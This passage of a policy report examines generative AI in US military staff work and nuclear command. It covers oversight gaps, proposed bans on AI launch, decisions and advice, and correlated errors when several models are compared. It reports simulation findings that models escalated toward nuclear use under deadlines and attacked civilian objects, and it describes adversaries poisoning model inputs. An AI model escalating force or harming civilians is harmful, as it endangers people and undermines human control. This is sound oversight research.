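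Most of this would transfer easily to staff papers. An officer could treat a model's paragraph as unverified, record which model wrote it, and have a person review and approve it before it reaches a commander. Neither the 2020 principles nor the January strategy requires any of that. Some difference is reasonable, because a programmer can run code to see whether it works, but nobody can test a plan for deterring a blockade that way. This justifies testing advice differently, but it does not explain why a programmer must record which model they used and a staff officer need not.

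Units could fill some of the gap themselves, but Levinson (2025) found that small teams mostly did not measure the quality of their models' output. When asked, members either did not know that they should or did not know where to start. *How to Keep Generative AI from Crashing in Combat* gives one officer's impression from before GenAI.mil opened, but Levinson, a Space Force lieutenant colonel with more than 20 years in the AI business, was in a position to see how units worked.

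Levinson proposes that each team appoint one person, an expert in the team's subject but not necessarily in algorithms, to check every output before it goes into a briefing. This person would also keep 20 to 50 test questions for each task and rerun them whenever the model or the prompt changed. The scheme needs few resources, and the tests should reveal when a new model starts to drop caveats from most of its summaries. A test this short would often miss rarer faults. The scheme also relies on one person keeping up with a whole team, which is hardest in a crisis.

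### Why the weapons directive leaves advice out

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the Pentagon's best-known rule on AI. It covers weapons, though people sometimes assume that it covers all military uses of AI. It applies to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets a person has selected. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

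When a person reads options drafted by a language model and gives the order, the directive's requirement for human judgement is met, even if that person knows nothing about the situation beyond what the model wrote. The directive guards against weapons that act without a human decision, so it does not address the concern that someone in a crisis will base a decision on bad text.

It is unclear whether a model counts as part of a weapon when software passes the model's choice of targets to the weapon with little or no review. The more steps the military automates between the model's choice and the weapon, the stronger the case for treating the model as part of the weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions instead of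 replacing them.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (NSPM-11) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive and then review it every year. The update was due in September but had apparently not appeared by early December. It is supposed to ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". That wording is broad enough for the drafters to mention decision support, but they would be adding it to a directive about weapons. The existing text applies until they finish.

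### Three options in a standoff at sea

Suppose a foreign coast guard is blocking a supply ship bound for an ally's outpost, and an American destroyer is two hours away. A staff officer at fleet headquarters decides to ask a language model for three response options.

The rules are clear on the first decision, which system to use. The destroyer's position and orders are classified, so the officer may not type them into GenAI.mil as it stood at the end of August and needs an approved model on a classified network. Leaving out the classified details may not be enough, because under US classification rules a collection of unclassified facts can itself be classified if together they reveal something new. A list of American options in a live standoff might well do so.

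The officer then writes the prompt. The principles and the strategy do not address this step, though the wording can change the model's answer. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was far more likely to use nuclear weapons when it faced a deadline. An officer who knew this might ask the question twice, with and without the two-hour limit, and compare the answers. No rule would prompt other officers to make this comparison.

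The model returns three options: send the destroyer alongside, have aircraft drop supplies, or protest and wait. The supplier's usage policy should not prevent this, because the contract ought to permit any lawful use. Whether anyone has tested the model on this kind of question depends on the command. The principles call for tests suited to a system's defined uses, but "answers questions from staff" is a very broad use.

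Suppose the model writes in the first option that the coast guard vessel carries no heavy weapons. The officer is responsible for the paper and would be blamed if the claim were false. But the 2020 principles and the strategy do not require anyone to trace the claim to an intelligence report or approve the model's text before it goes further. If the officer had instead used the model to change a few lines of safety-critical code, a human would have had to review and approve the change.

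When the options go into a staff paper, neither document requires the officer to mention the model. A commander who reads three options may assume that the staff considered and rejected many others. Federal records law may require the headquarters to keep some of the exchange, but keeping a record does not notify the commander that the officer used a model.

From here on, older and stronger rules apply. The commander needs authority for the chosen action, and the rules of engagement and the law of war limit what the destroyer may do. If an option involved an armed drone boat that could pick its own targets, Directive 3000.09 would cover the boat. A military lawyer who reviews the plan will strike out an unlawful option whether a model or a captain thought of it. But sending the destroyer alongside is probably lawful, so the lawyer has no particular reason to ask how the staff know that the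 other ship is lightly armed.

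## Should AI be barred from the nuclear decision chain, and has it been?

Several nuclear-armed governments have promised that a person will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but none seems to have promised to keep AI out of the advice that person relies on. Without making the decision, a language model could affect it at several points in the chain, from the first warning onwards.

### What a model could do at each step

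In the United States, the nuclear decision chain starts with satellites and radars. The software that detects missiles in their signals is not a language model, but a language model could process related text, for instance by matching a radar track to a notice that another country plans to launch a research rocket.

Officers then assess whether the attack is real, how large it is and who launched it. A model could combine the sensor reports with that week's intelligence in one paragraph, which might make a false alarm more convincing. For example, if the paragraph mentioned that the opponent had been moving troops, officers would have a political reason to believe a faulty sensor.

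If the threat still looks possible, a model could transcribe the warning conferences and summarise them for each person who joins. The president's first account of the attack might then be a model's summary, and the people on the call would have little time to correct it.

The president also needs options. Military planners can prepare these in peacetime, and a model could help them choose targets months before a crisis. It could also write new options during a war, as forces move and weapons are lost. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, warns that an algorithm could give leaders a menu of such options when they have little time to act. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons.

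After the president chooses an option, the military authenticates the order and passes it to the crews who launch the weapons. A model could check that the order follows the right format. In principle, software could also choose the option or send the launch command.

Outsiders know little about how much AI is already used in nuclear decision-making. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote in the Arms Control Association's journal in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. Six months later the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, told Congress that AI was now "integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams", as Kimball reports. Both accounts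 can be true, because the command analyses much data unrelated to a launch. A 2026 interview in War on the Rocks says the Pentagon is concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, with some use in protecting nuclear command systems from cyberattack. If so, AI is more likely to influence a nuclear decision through an ordinary intelligence paper than through the launch system.

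### Bans on launch, decision and advice

People who call for "human control" of nuclear weapons may mean any of three bans. A launch ban would forbid machines from firing a nuclear weapon or sending the command that fires it. A decision ban would forbid machines from choosing whether to fire. An advice ban would forbid using AI to produce the assessments and options that a person uses to decide.

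A system could break a ban on machines launching nuclear weapons while respecting a ban on machines deciding to use them, or the reverse. If a leader orders a computer to retaliate if the capital is destroyed, the machine carries out the launch, but a person has made the decision in advance. The Soviet Perimeter system came close to this, although a few officers still had to act. The reverse happens when a computer chooses the response and a crew launches it under orders to follow the computer's output.

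| Step | What a language model could do | Ban that would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Match a radar track to a notice of a rocket launch | Advice |
| Attack assessment | Draft the judgement that an attack is real | Advice |
| Conference | Summarise the call for the president | Advice |
| Options | Choose targets or rank responses | Advice, or a narrower ban on AI in targeting |
| Order | Pick the option in the president's place | Decision |
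| Execution | Send the launch command | Launch |

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that no government is likely to hand a launch decision to a machine, and that the greater danger is that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines. An earlier article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that keeping AI from taking independent control of nuclear weapons does little to prevent unintended launches.

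These arguments show that launch and decision bans are insufficient, but the bans may still be needed. Perimeter is evidence that a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike can find automation attractive. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* treats automated retaliation as highly risky and advises states to avoid it. The best time to adopt a ban is while no government wants such a system, because governments then give up little by agreeing to one.

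### What governments have promised

| Measure | Operative words | Legal force | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use | Declared policy | Restated in 2026 |
| Working paper by the United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "Human control and involvement" for actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Political statement | No sign of withdrawal |
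| The 2024 Framework | Agencies may not remove the human in the loop from actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions | Binding on agencies | Rescinded on 5 June 2026 |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | "Maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement | No sign of withdrawal |
| Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defence act | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Statute, but only a statement of policy | In force |
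| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems | Not binding | Adopted, 118 to 9 |

The 2022 statements do not ban AI advice. Their use of the word "informing" requires a person to take part in informing the leader, but it allows AI to take part as well. If a model drafts an attack assessment and an officer reads it before passing it on, there is a human in the loop, even if the officer had only forty seconds and no access to the sensor data. The statements do not specify how much time or information the person must have. Shanahan also points out that the joint paper by the United States, Britain and France does not mention AI.

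Of these measures, only the 2024 Framework instructed US agencies to keep a human in the loop for "informing" the President's decisions. Its repeal did not necessarily end the underlying policy, which is two years older than the Framework. Kimball quotes the US report to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, held in spring 2026, as promising a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions". The Trump administration had therefore adopted the promise as its own shortly before June, when it cancelled the rule that required agencies to follow it. A replacement could be in the unpublished governance policy or its classified annex.

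Section 1638 is the only commitment that Congress has put into law. The text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, contains no prohibition, penalty or reporting requirement. It protects human action in the "execution" of a president's decision but omits the word "informing". It also supports using AI to strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient. The advocacy group Encode, which helped develop the provision, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it keeps human judgement over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The drafters probably intended this, but the text covers only what happens after the president has decided.

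The fiscal 2026 defence act devotes a subtitle to AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The act probably added no new commitment on nuclear weapons, because Kimball's July 2026 list of commitments includes section 1638 of an earlier act but nothing from this one.

Presidents Biden and Xi made their statement in Lima on 16 November 2024. They did not sign an agreement, and each government published its own account of the meeting. The statement amounts to a ban on AI making the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it does not mention AI's use in warning or advice. Russia has not joined the statement, but it told the 2026 treaty conference that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. That wording would still allow a language model to draft every option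 that Russia's leaders consider.

Diplomats have tried once to get wider agreement on the word "informing" and failed. The State Department's draft of a 2023 declaration on the military use of AI asked all governments to keep human control over actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. The published version does not mention nuclear weapons. Shanahan and Kimball both note the deletion, but neither explains it.

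### The vote at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is broader than the Biden–Xi statement because it covers whole command, control and communications systems, not only the final decision. It lists shortened response times, automation bias and hallucinations (facts that a model invents) among the dangers. The Assembly urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to voluntarily tell other governments how they carry out those policies. The resolution is not binding.

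The vote on 1 December 2025 was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. Six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states voted against: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). None of the nuclear-weapon states voted in favour, according to Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026).

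The resolution's opponents voted against a text whose preamble takes note of their own promises, in the Biden–Xi wording and in British and French policy on informing and executing decisions. They were therefore probably objecting to something other than human control. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US delegation also opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, fearing a first step towards "a global governance regime" with central control of the technology. The nuclear resolution would also have other governments discussing the inner workings of command systems, which nuclear-armed states treat as among their closest secrets.

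### The committee's text and Gillibrand's bill

Congress may replace the statement of policy with a prohibition. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties have sought such a ban since 2023, according to the Arms Control Association.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who sits on the committee, had introduced her own bill on 2 June 2026. Her office announced in *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026) that the bill would prohibit the use of AI "to target or launch" nuclear weapons. The committee's draft, finished eight days later, did not include the ban on targeting.

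A model could read a list of 500 military sites and recommend which 40 a nuclear option should strike. The committee's text would probably allow this, because the president would still decide whether to use the option, but a targeting ban would prevent it. Human approval is a weak safeguard here, since a president choosing among three options in ten minutes will not examine 40 targets in each. A badly chosen target could also make an attack that the president intended as limited look like the start of an all-out one, for example if the strike destroyed an opponent's warning radar or hit a site near the capital. In Drinkall's simulations of conventional war, all three models attacked civilian objects, which is some reason not to let models choose nuclear targets.

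The two texts also differ on launching. The committee's wording depends on the word "decision", so a government could argue that a machine carrying out a leader's standing order to retaliate has not made a decision. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the committee's clause as essentially banning the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons, and a court or a Pentagon lawyer might well agree. Gillibrand's bill avoids the argument by also naming the "execution of the launch or detonation".

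Her bill is more complicated than its press release, however. Section 3 of the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) classes AI used for nuclear targeting or launch as a "high-consequence" application. Before anyone could deploy such an application, an under secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior would have to find in writing that it met eight requirements. These include realistic testing, a record of known ways it can fail, logs for later investigators, and a fallback if it breaks down. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice before a first deployment, though in extraordinary circumstances the Pentagon could wait until 48 hours afterwards. A use that the law forbids would need no such procedure, so the final text would have to make clear which rule prevails. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026)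 describes the bill's organising principle as letting AI support human judgement in these decisions but not replace it, which is weaker than a ban.

Neither text would keep a model out of attack assessment. Section 4 of Gillibrand's bill lets AI support analysis and recommendations, as long as it does not "substitute for accountable human judgment". The bill would require that decision-makers have enough information to understand the basis for a significant recommendation, but only "to the extent technically feasible". This may not be feasible at all with a language model, because engineers often cannot explain why it wrote one sentence and not another, so the qualification would exempt the systems that leaders have most reason to question from the requirement.

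### The case for keeping AI out of the advice

Nuclear advice should be treated differently from other staff work mainly because there may be so little time to check it. An analyst who doubts a model's summary of a trade dispute can reread the cables the next day, but a missile launched from a submarine may leave only minutes to respond. Shanahan warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence.

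A model that summarises warning data could also hide the kind of evidence that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when displays disagreed with the sensors or with one another. Its summary might omit the disagreement or explain it away. Officers with access to the raw data would have some protection, provided they still checked it after reading a summary that seemed complete.

An opponent might also try to corrupt a model's advice. Shanahan describes forged recordings of leaders and disinformation written to distort the indicators that warn of an attack. People can fall for these too, but a model that reads thousands of reports may take in many planted items before any person sees one. A single deception could then affect every office that uses the same model.

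There are some good objections to the case for barring AI. Leaders without AI also misread opponents, overlook reports and listen to forceful advisers, and nobody has compared their nuclear judgements with and without a model's help. A model asked to argue against the prevailing view might also supply the argument that a warning is false when nobody else in a tense conference is willing to make it. That possibility is worth testing in exercises, but it is a poor reason to use a model in a real conference, because a government would have no chance to correct a wrong guess about a nuclear attack.

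Even the critics do not call for a complete ban on AI advice. Kimball wants to keep AI out of choosing targets, both in war plans and during a war. For early warning, he asks only that software stay physically disconnected from the authority to launch. Shanahan sees value in AI for warhead design and safety, and asks leaders to require disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options. He would also prohibit uses outright where studies find that the combined effects are too dangerous.

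### Could AI give leaders more time?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* makes the case for AI in early warning, where software that processed satellite, radar and other signals faster could give leaders more time to decide. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes benefits in planning and in predicting when equipment will need repair, provided that people still make the critical decisions.

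AI might also prevent some false alarms by connecting information officials already have. In January 1995, Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile. Norway had notified Moscow weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the crews. A language model could do a good job of matching notices to radar tracks, and an officer could check the match by reading the notice.

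A rough calculation suggests how much AI could help by filtering out false warnings. American duty officers conferred about possible threats roughly 100 times a year in 1979 and 1980. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year and that the system never misses one. Each warning then has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being real. If AI removed nine-tenths of the false warnings without losing a real one, officers would deal with about 10 a year, each with about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real. This would be a considerable gain because officers could examine each warning more carefully, but the right starting assumption would still be that it is false. Automation bias could undo the benefit if officers came to believe whatever a normally reliable filter let through.

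If AI cut an assessment from five minutes to one, a president could have four more minutes to think, or commanders could come to expect an answer four minutes sooner. Kimball fears a faster tempo of operations. According to Shanahan, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to human authority. A government that wants the extra time for deliberation would have to write that into its procedures, for example by forbidding officers to present options before a fixed point in an incoming missile's flight.

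Most of the promised gains come from processing signals, matching records and maintaining equipment, none of which requires a language model to judge an opponent's intentions or recommend a response. A government could use AI for detection and still keep generated text out of attack assessments, conference summaries and nuclear options, without losing much of the warning time that supporters hope for.

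### Where would a ban begin?

A legal ban on AI advice would have to define AI. Gillibrand's bill uses the definition in a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set. A computer that predicts where a missile will land arguably fits that definition. A complete ban on AI advice that relied on it might outlaw parts of the existing warning system, so drafters would need to name language models or particular tasks.

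They would also have to decide where nuclear advice starts. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications systems, and Shanahan also counts many ordinary sensors and networks that feed into them or could. Suppose an analyst has a model summarise 300 reports on troop movements on Monday, for a paper that has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. On Friday an alarm sounds, and an adviser who read the paper tells the president that the opponent has been preparing for war. The model has informed a nuclear decision, but nobody could have known on Monday that it would. An advice ban broad enough to cover the summary would cover nearly all intelligence work. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) had already criticised the main international efforts for not dealing adequately with AI that supports decisions, and this blurred boundary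 is one reason that doing so would be hard.

A rule tied to particular documents would be easier to follow, because duty officers know when they are writing one of them. It could forbid generated text in attack assessments, summaries of warning conferences and nuclear options, no matter who reviews it afterwards. The ban would not cover Monday's paper. The best protection there is the disclosure Shanahan proposes, so that the adviser at least knows a model helped to write it.

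"Human control" needs a definition too. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball complains that nuclear-armed states have no agreed definitions, rules or means of accountability for keeping a human in the loop, and have held no sustained talks on how each would do so. *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a feature in the November issue of the Arms Control Association's journal, also calls for agreements between states that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. A usable definition might set a minimum time for review, guarantee access to the sensor data and give the officer a real power to reject the assessment, but governments have published nothing that specific.

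### Can one country check another's promise?

The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of one another's nuclear weapons. A country can often use satellite images to count a rival's missile silos and bombers and check whether it is keeping an agreed limit on launchers, but the images can't show whether a person or a program decides to use them.

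Inspecting for compliance would be difficult. A government that opened its command software to foreign inspectors might show them how to disable it, and could change the software after they left. Inspectors could watch an officer approve an assessment without learning whether that officer ever rejects one. Physical separation would be somewhat easier to demonstrate, because inspectors could check that no cable joins a warning computer to the launch network. They would still have to take the host's word that no other computer was connected. An advice ban would be the hardest to verify, since a single analyst with access to a model could break it.

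Kimball therefore proposes regular reports by military officials, independent audits and a standing group of government experts to discuss them. Reports can be false, but they would put a government's claims on record, where its own legislators, auditors and whistleblowers could challenge them. They might also calm a rival. Shanahan argues that the belief that a country is reducing human oversight of its nuclear forces could be destabilising, even if it is false.

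The lack of verification matters more for some bans than for others. A country that gives up automatic retaliation may want proof that its rival has done the same, particularly if it fears a first strike against its leaders. But keeping AI-generated text out of a country's own attack assessments mainly protects that country from its own mistakes, whatever its rival does. A government could therefore adopt this rule alone and have its own inspectors enforce it.

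## Does consulting several different models make advice safer?

Even a strict ban on AI in nuclear advice would not cover most crisis papers, so staff would still need a way to catch a model's mistakes. One proposal, called model diversity, is to put important questions to several independently built models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This catches errors, but fewer than one might expect, because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

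### How a comparison would work

Suppose a defence ministry wants to know whether a foreign brigade has left its base. A workable procedure could have five steps.

1. An official with no stake in the answer writes one neutrally worded question. It asks for a yes or no, a probability and the supporting documents.
2. Each model searches the intelligence files with its own search tool. If a single tool gave every model the same false report, they could all agree for that reason alone.
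3. Each model answers several times without seeing the other models' answers. Software keeps the answers sealed until the last one arrives.
4. A person compares the answers and the documents behind them.
5. Any disagreement goes to an analyst who can read the original reports and hold back the paper.

Each model answers without access to the others' answers, because a model shown another's answer may simply agree with it. Each model is also run several times on the same prompt to show how much its own answers vary. Tests by Jensen and colleagues showed that one model's answers to the same prompt often differ from run to run, so if two models are each run only once, their answers could differ by chance.

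Comparing the documents can also reveal omissions. If one document cites a satellite image that another leaves out, the analyst learns of an image that checking the second document alone would not have revealed.

A third model would be a poor choice for comparing the models' answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models used as judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake itself.

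*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a similar rule that Swedish State Railways used for signals around Gothenburg. If two separately written programs gave different results, the signals turned red. A government can't pause a crisis when models disagree, so it would have to decide in advance how to handle a disputed claim. Staff could leave the claim out of their paper, or give both answers and say that analysts are still checking.

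### How shared errors weaken the warning

Suppose two models each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly with probability p, and their errors have correlation r. If r = 0, an error by one model doesn't change the probability that the other is wrong, and if r = 1, both are wrong whenever either is.

Count each error as 1 and each correct answer as 0. The correlation is then the probability that both models err, minus the p² expected of independent models, divided by p(1 − p). Rearranging gives:

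P(both wrong) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

The models disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2p(1 − p)(1 − r). The table shows the results for models that are each wrong 10% of the time.

| Correlation r | Both wrong | Models disagree | Share of the first model's errors that the second exposes | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 90% | 1.2% |
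| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 45% | 6.0% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 3.6% | 18% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, both models are wrong at the same time more than five times as often as independent models would be, and they disagree half as often. If an office that tracks how often the models disagree saw the rate fall from 18% to 9%, staff might think the models had become more accurate, when in fact their errors had become correlated.

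Consulting several models is a little safer when a question has more than two possible answers, because two wrong models may choose different wrong answers, and their disagreement would still trigger a warning.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers ran into this problem long before language models existed. Some had hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and using the answer that most of the programs gave. To test the idea, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities independently write a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of a million tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently.

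Students who had never met made the same mistakes. For example, more than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies. The agents produced 48 usable programs. Two or more programs failed together in 429 out of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Taking the majority answer of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

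One very poor program, which failed 10,469 times, accounted for more than half of the original average. Two better programs could outvote it. But the worst groups of three still failed 419 times, probably because many agents had made the same mistake about circles. Comparing answers therefore works well against a fault in one model but poorly against a misconception that most of the models share.

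### How often do language models share errors?

Kim and colleagues analysed the answers of more than 350 models. On a set of 14,042 questions with four options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Using more accurate models may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch by comparing the models' answers.

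In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other or contradicted it. This is close to an analyst's task of checking whether a report supports a claim. The average correlation (r) between the models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r), the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, and their unanimous answers were right only 90.9% of the time. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed.

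Stronger models still share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used GPT, Claude and Grok models to judge which of two responses was better. The models were about 92% accurate, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula for two models, a second model would expose about 40% of the first one's errors, compared with 92% if their errors were independent.

Forecasting is closer to the questions leaders ask in a crisis. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini gave probabilities for 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of the correlation comes from the events themselves. If two forecasters sensibly give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both are off by 90 percentage points even if they share no flaw. But the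 models also all overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If an official asked whether an opponent would attack by Friday, three such models might all overestimate the chance of an attack.

Shared errors are also a danger when models interpret people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models read tutoring conversations and tried to work out why students were struggling with mathematics. They agreed with one another more than with the human experts' reference answers. An opponent's intentions are harder to establish than a student's misunderstanding, so an agency would be even less likely to notice such a pattern.

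Some results are more encouraging. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 questions. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models was unanimous and wrong on only 2–3% of 198 problems. In one of those unanimous errors, all four gave a chemical energy in the wrong unit.

How much the models' errors overlap depends heavily on the models and the task. An intelligence agency would need to measure this on its own past questions whose answers it later learned, such as whether a reported mobilisation had taken place.

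### Why models make the same mistakes

Developers train their models on much of the same internet text, so all of the models can learn a false claim that many websites repeat. Later training may also make their answers more similar, because developers reward responses that people prefer. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) attributes similar answers to this kind of training. Spiro lists this training as one possible cause, along with shared text and similar designs, but does not separate their effects.

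Some developers also train a new model on an older model's answers, a method called distillation. The new model can pick up the older model's mistakes along with its knowledge, even if different companies sell the two. Kim and colleagues found one pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, so the cause is unclear.

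Difficult questions produce shared errors too, as the students' programs showed, so a human reviewer may make the same mistake as a model. Spiro found that human forecasters' errors before ChatGPT varied by subject in a similar way to the models' errors, which suggests that models learned some biases from human writing. This is weak evidence because the comparison covered only five subject areas, but it is a reason for reviewers to check original reports instead of relying on an answer's plausibility.

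### Choosing a useful second model

Asking the same model again adds little independence. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, ten copies of one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using different model families usually helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 model configurations to check product data, found an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. But in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), errors were not distinguishably more correlated within families than between them, so using different families does not guarantee more independent advice.

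In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) offer a way to screen pairs of models before an agency has its own results. They collected answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and compressed each pair's text together, as a computer shrinks a file. Texts that share more patterns compress better together. After correcting for how often each character appeared, they found that the least similar pairs scored about half as high on a measure of shared failure as the most similar pairs. They did not test whether choosing a dissimilar pair makes a panel more accurate.

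A very different model may also be weaker. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, a panel that mixed leading and open-weight models shared fewer errors than the GPT, Claude and Grok panel, but its majority vote was less accurate (91.5% compared with 93.3%). Such a model could still be useful for raising warnings, as long as staff accept that many of its warnings will be wrong.

Voting can also reject the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. The procedure sends disagreements to a person because an analyst who reads the statute can sometimes recognize when a minority answer is correct, which no voting rule can do reliably.

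Analysts can't settle some questions by checking documents, even if they have all of them. For example, no document contains the correct answer to whether a government should threaten a blockade, and two models may disagree because both options are reasonable. Advisers can then consider the arguments each model gives, but the disagreement doesn't show that either model has failed.

### Time, and the temptation to choose

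Running a second model usually costs little compared with the staff time needed to resolve disagreements. Suppose a paper contains 200 factual claims, two models are each wrong about 10% of them, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The models will disagree on about 18 claims, which an analyst could check in three hours at ten minutes each. Checking all 200 would take more than 33 hours. Models with independent errors would reveal more mistakes, but they would disagree on about 36 claims, which would take six hours to check. With a two-hour deadline, the analyst would have to start with the claims that matter most to the decision.

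Consulting more models produces more disagreements. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that if 20 independent advisers were each right 90% of the time, the majority would almost always be right, but at least two advisers would dissent on about 61% of questions. Leaders who saw every split might lose confidence in sound advice. Sasahara and colleagues also cite experiments in which people treated correlated signals as independent, which would lead them to trust a unanimous panel too much. A briefing that reports agreement among three models should therefore include how often those models have been wrong together.

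An official may also go from model to model until one gives the answer they want. If each of three models independently has a 20% chance of recommending mobilisation, the chance that at least one recommends it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. An official who favours mobilising could then present that answer as the AI's advice. There is little direct evidence on how often people do this, but it is easy on a platform that offers several models. The best protection is to choose the models and the wording of the question before anyone sees an answer, and to show leaders every answer.

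### Several suppliers, but no required comparison

US policy gives agencies access to different models without requiring them to compare the answers. In NSPM-11, the White House gave defence and intelligence agencies until 3 October to update their purchasing rules so they could quickly adopt advanced models "from multiple vendors". The memorandum's stated aims are to avoid dependence on one supplier and to give staff models as advanced as those available to the public. An agency could therefore comply by giving one model to its analysts and another to its planners.

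GenAI.mil offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, so staff could already compare their answers to unclassified questions. For classified work, the eight companies with Pentagon agreements could provide a wider choice, though they may supply fewer than eight independent models.

NSPM-11 also orders agencies to work with companies to protect American models from "malicious distillation attacks", in which outsiders copy a model by training another on its answers. Distillation can also make cross-checking less reliable, because the copy may repeat the original's mistakes. Before using one product to check another, an agency should ask each supplier which underlying model it uses and whether that model was trained on another model's answers.

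## How can AI contributions to a decision be logged, kept and labelled?

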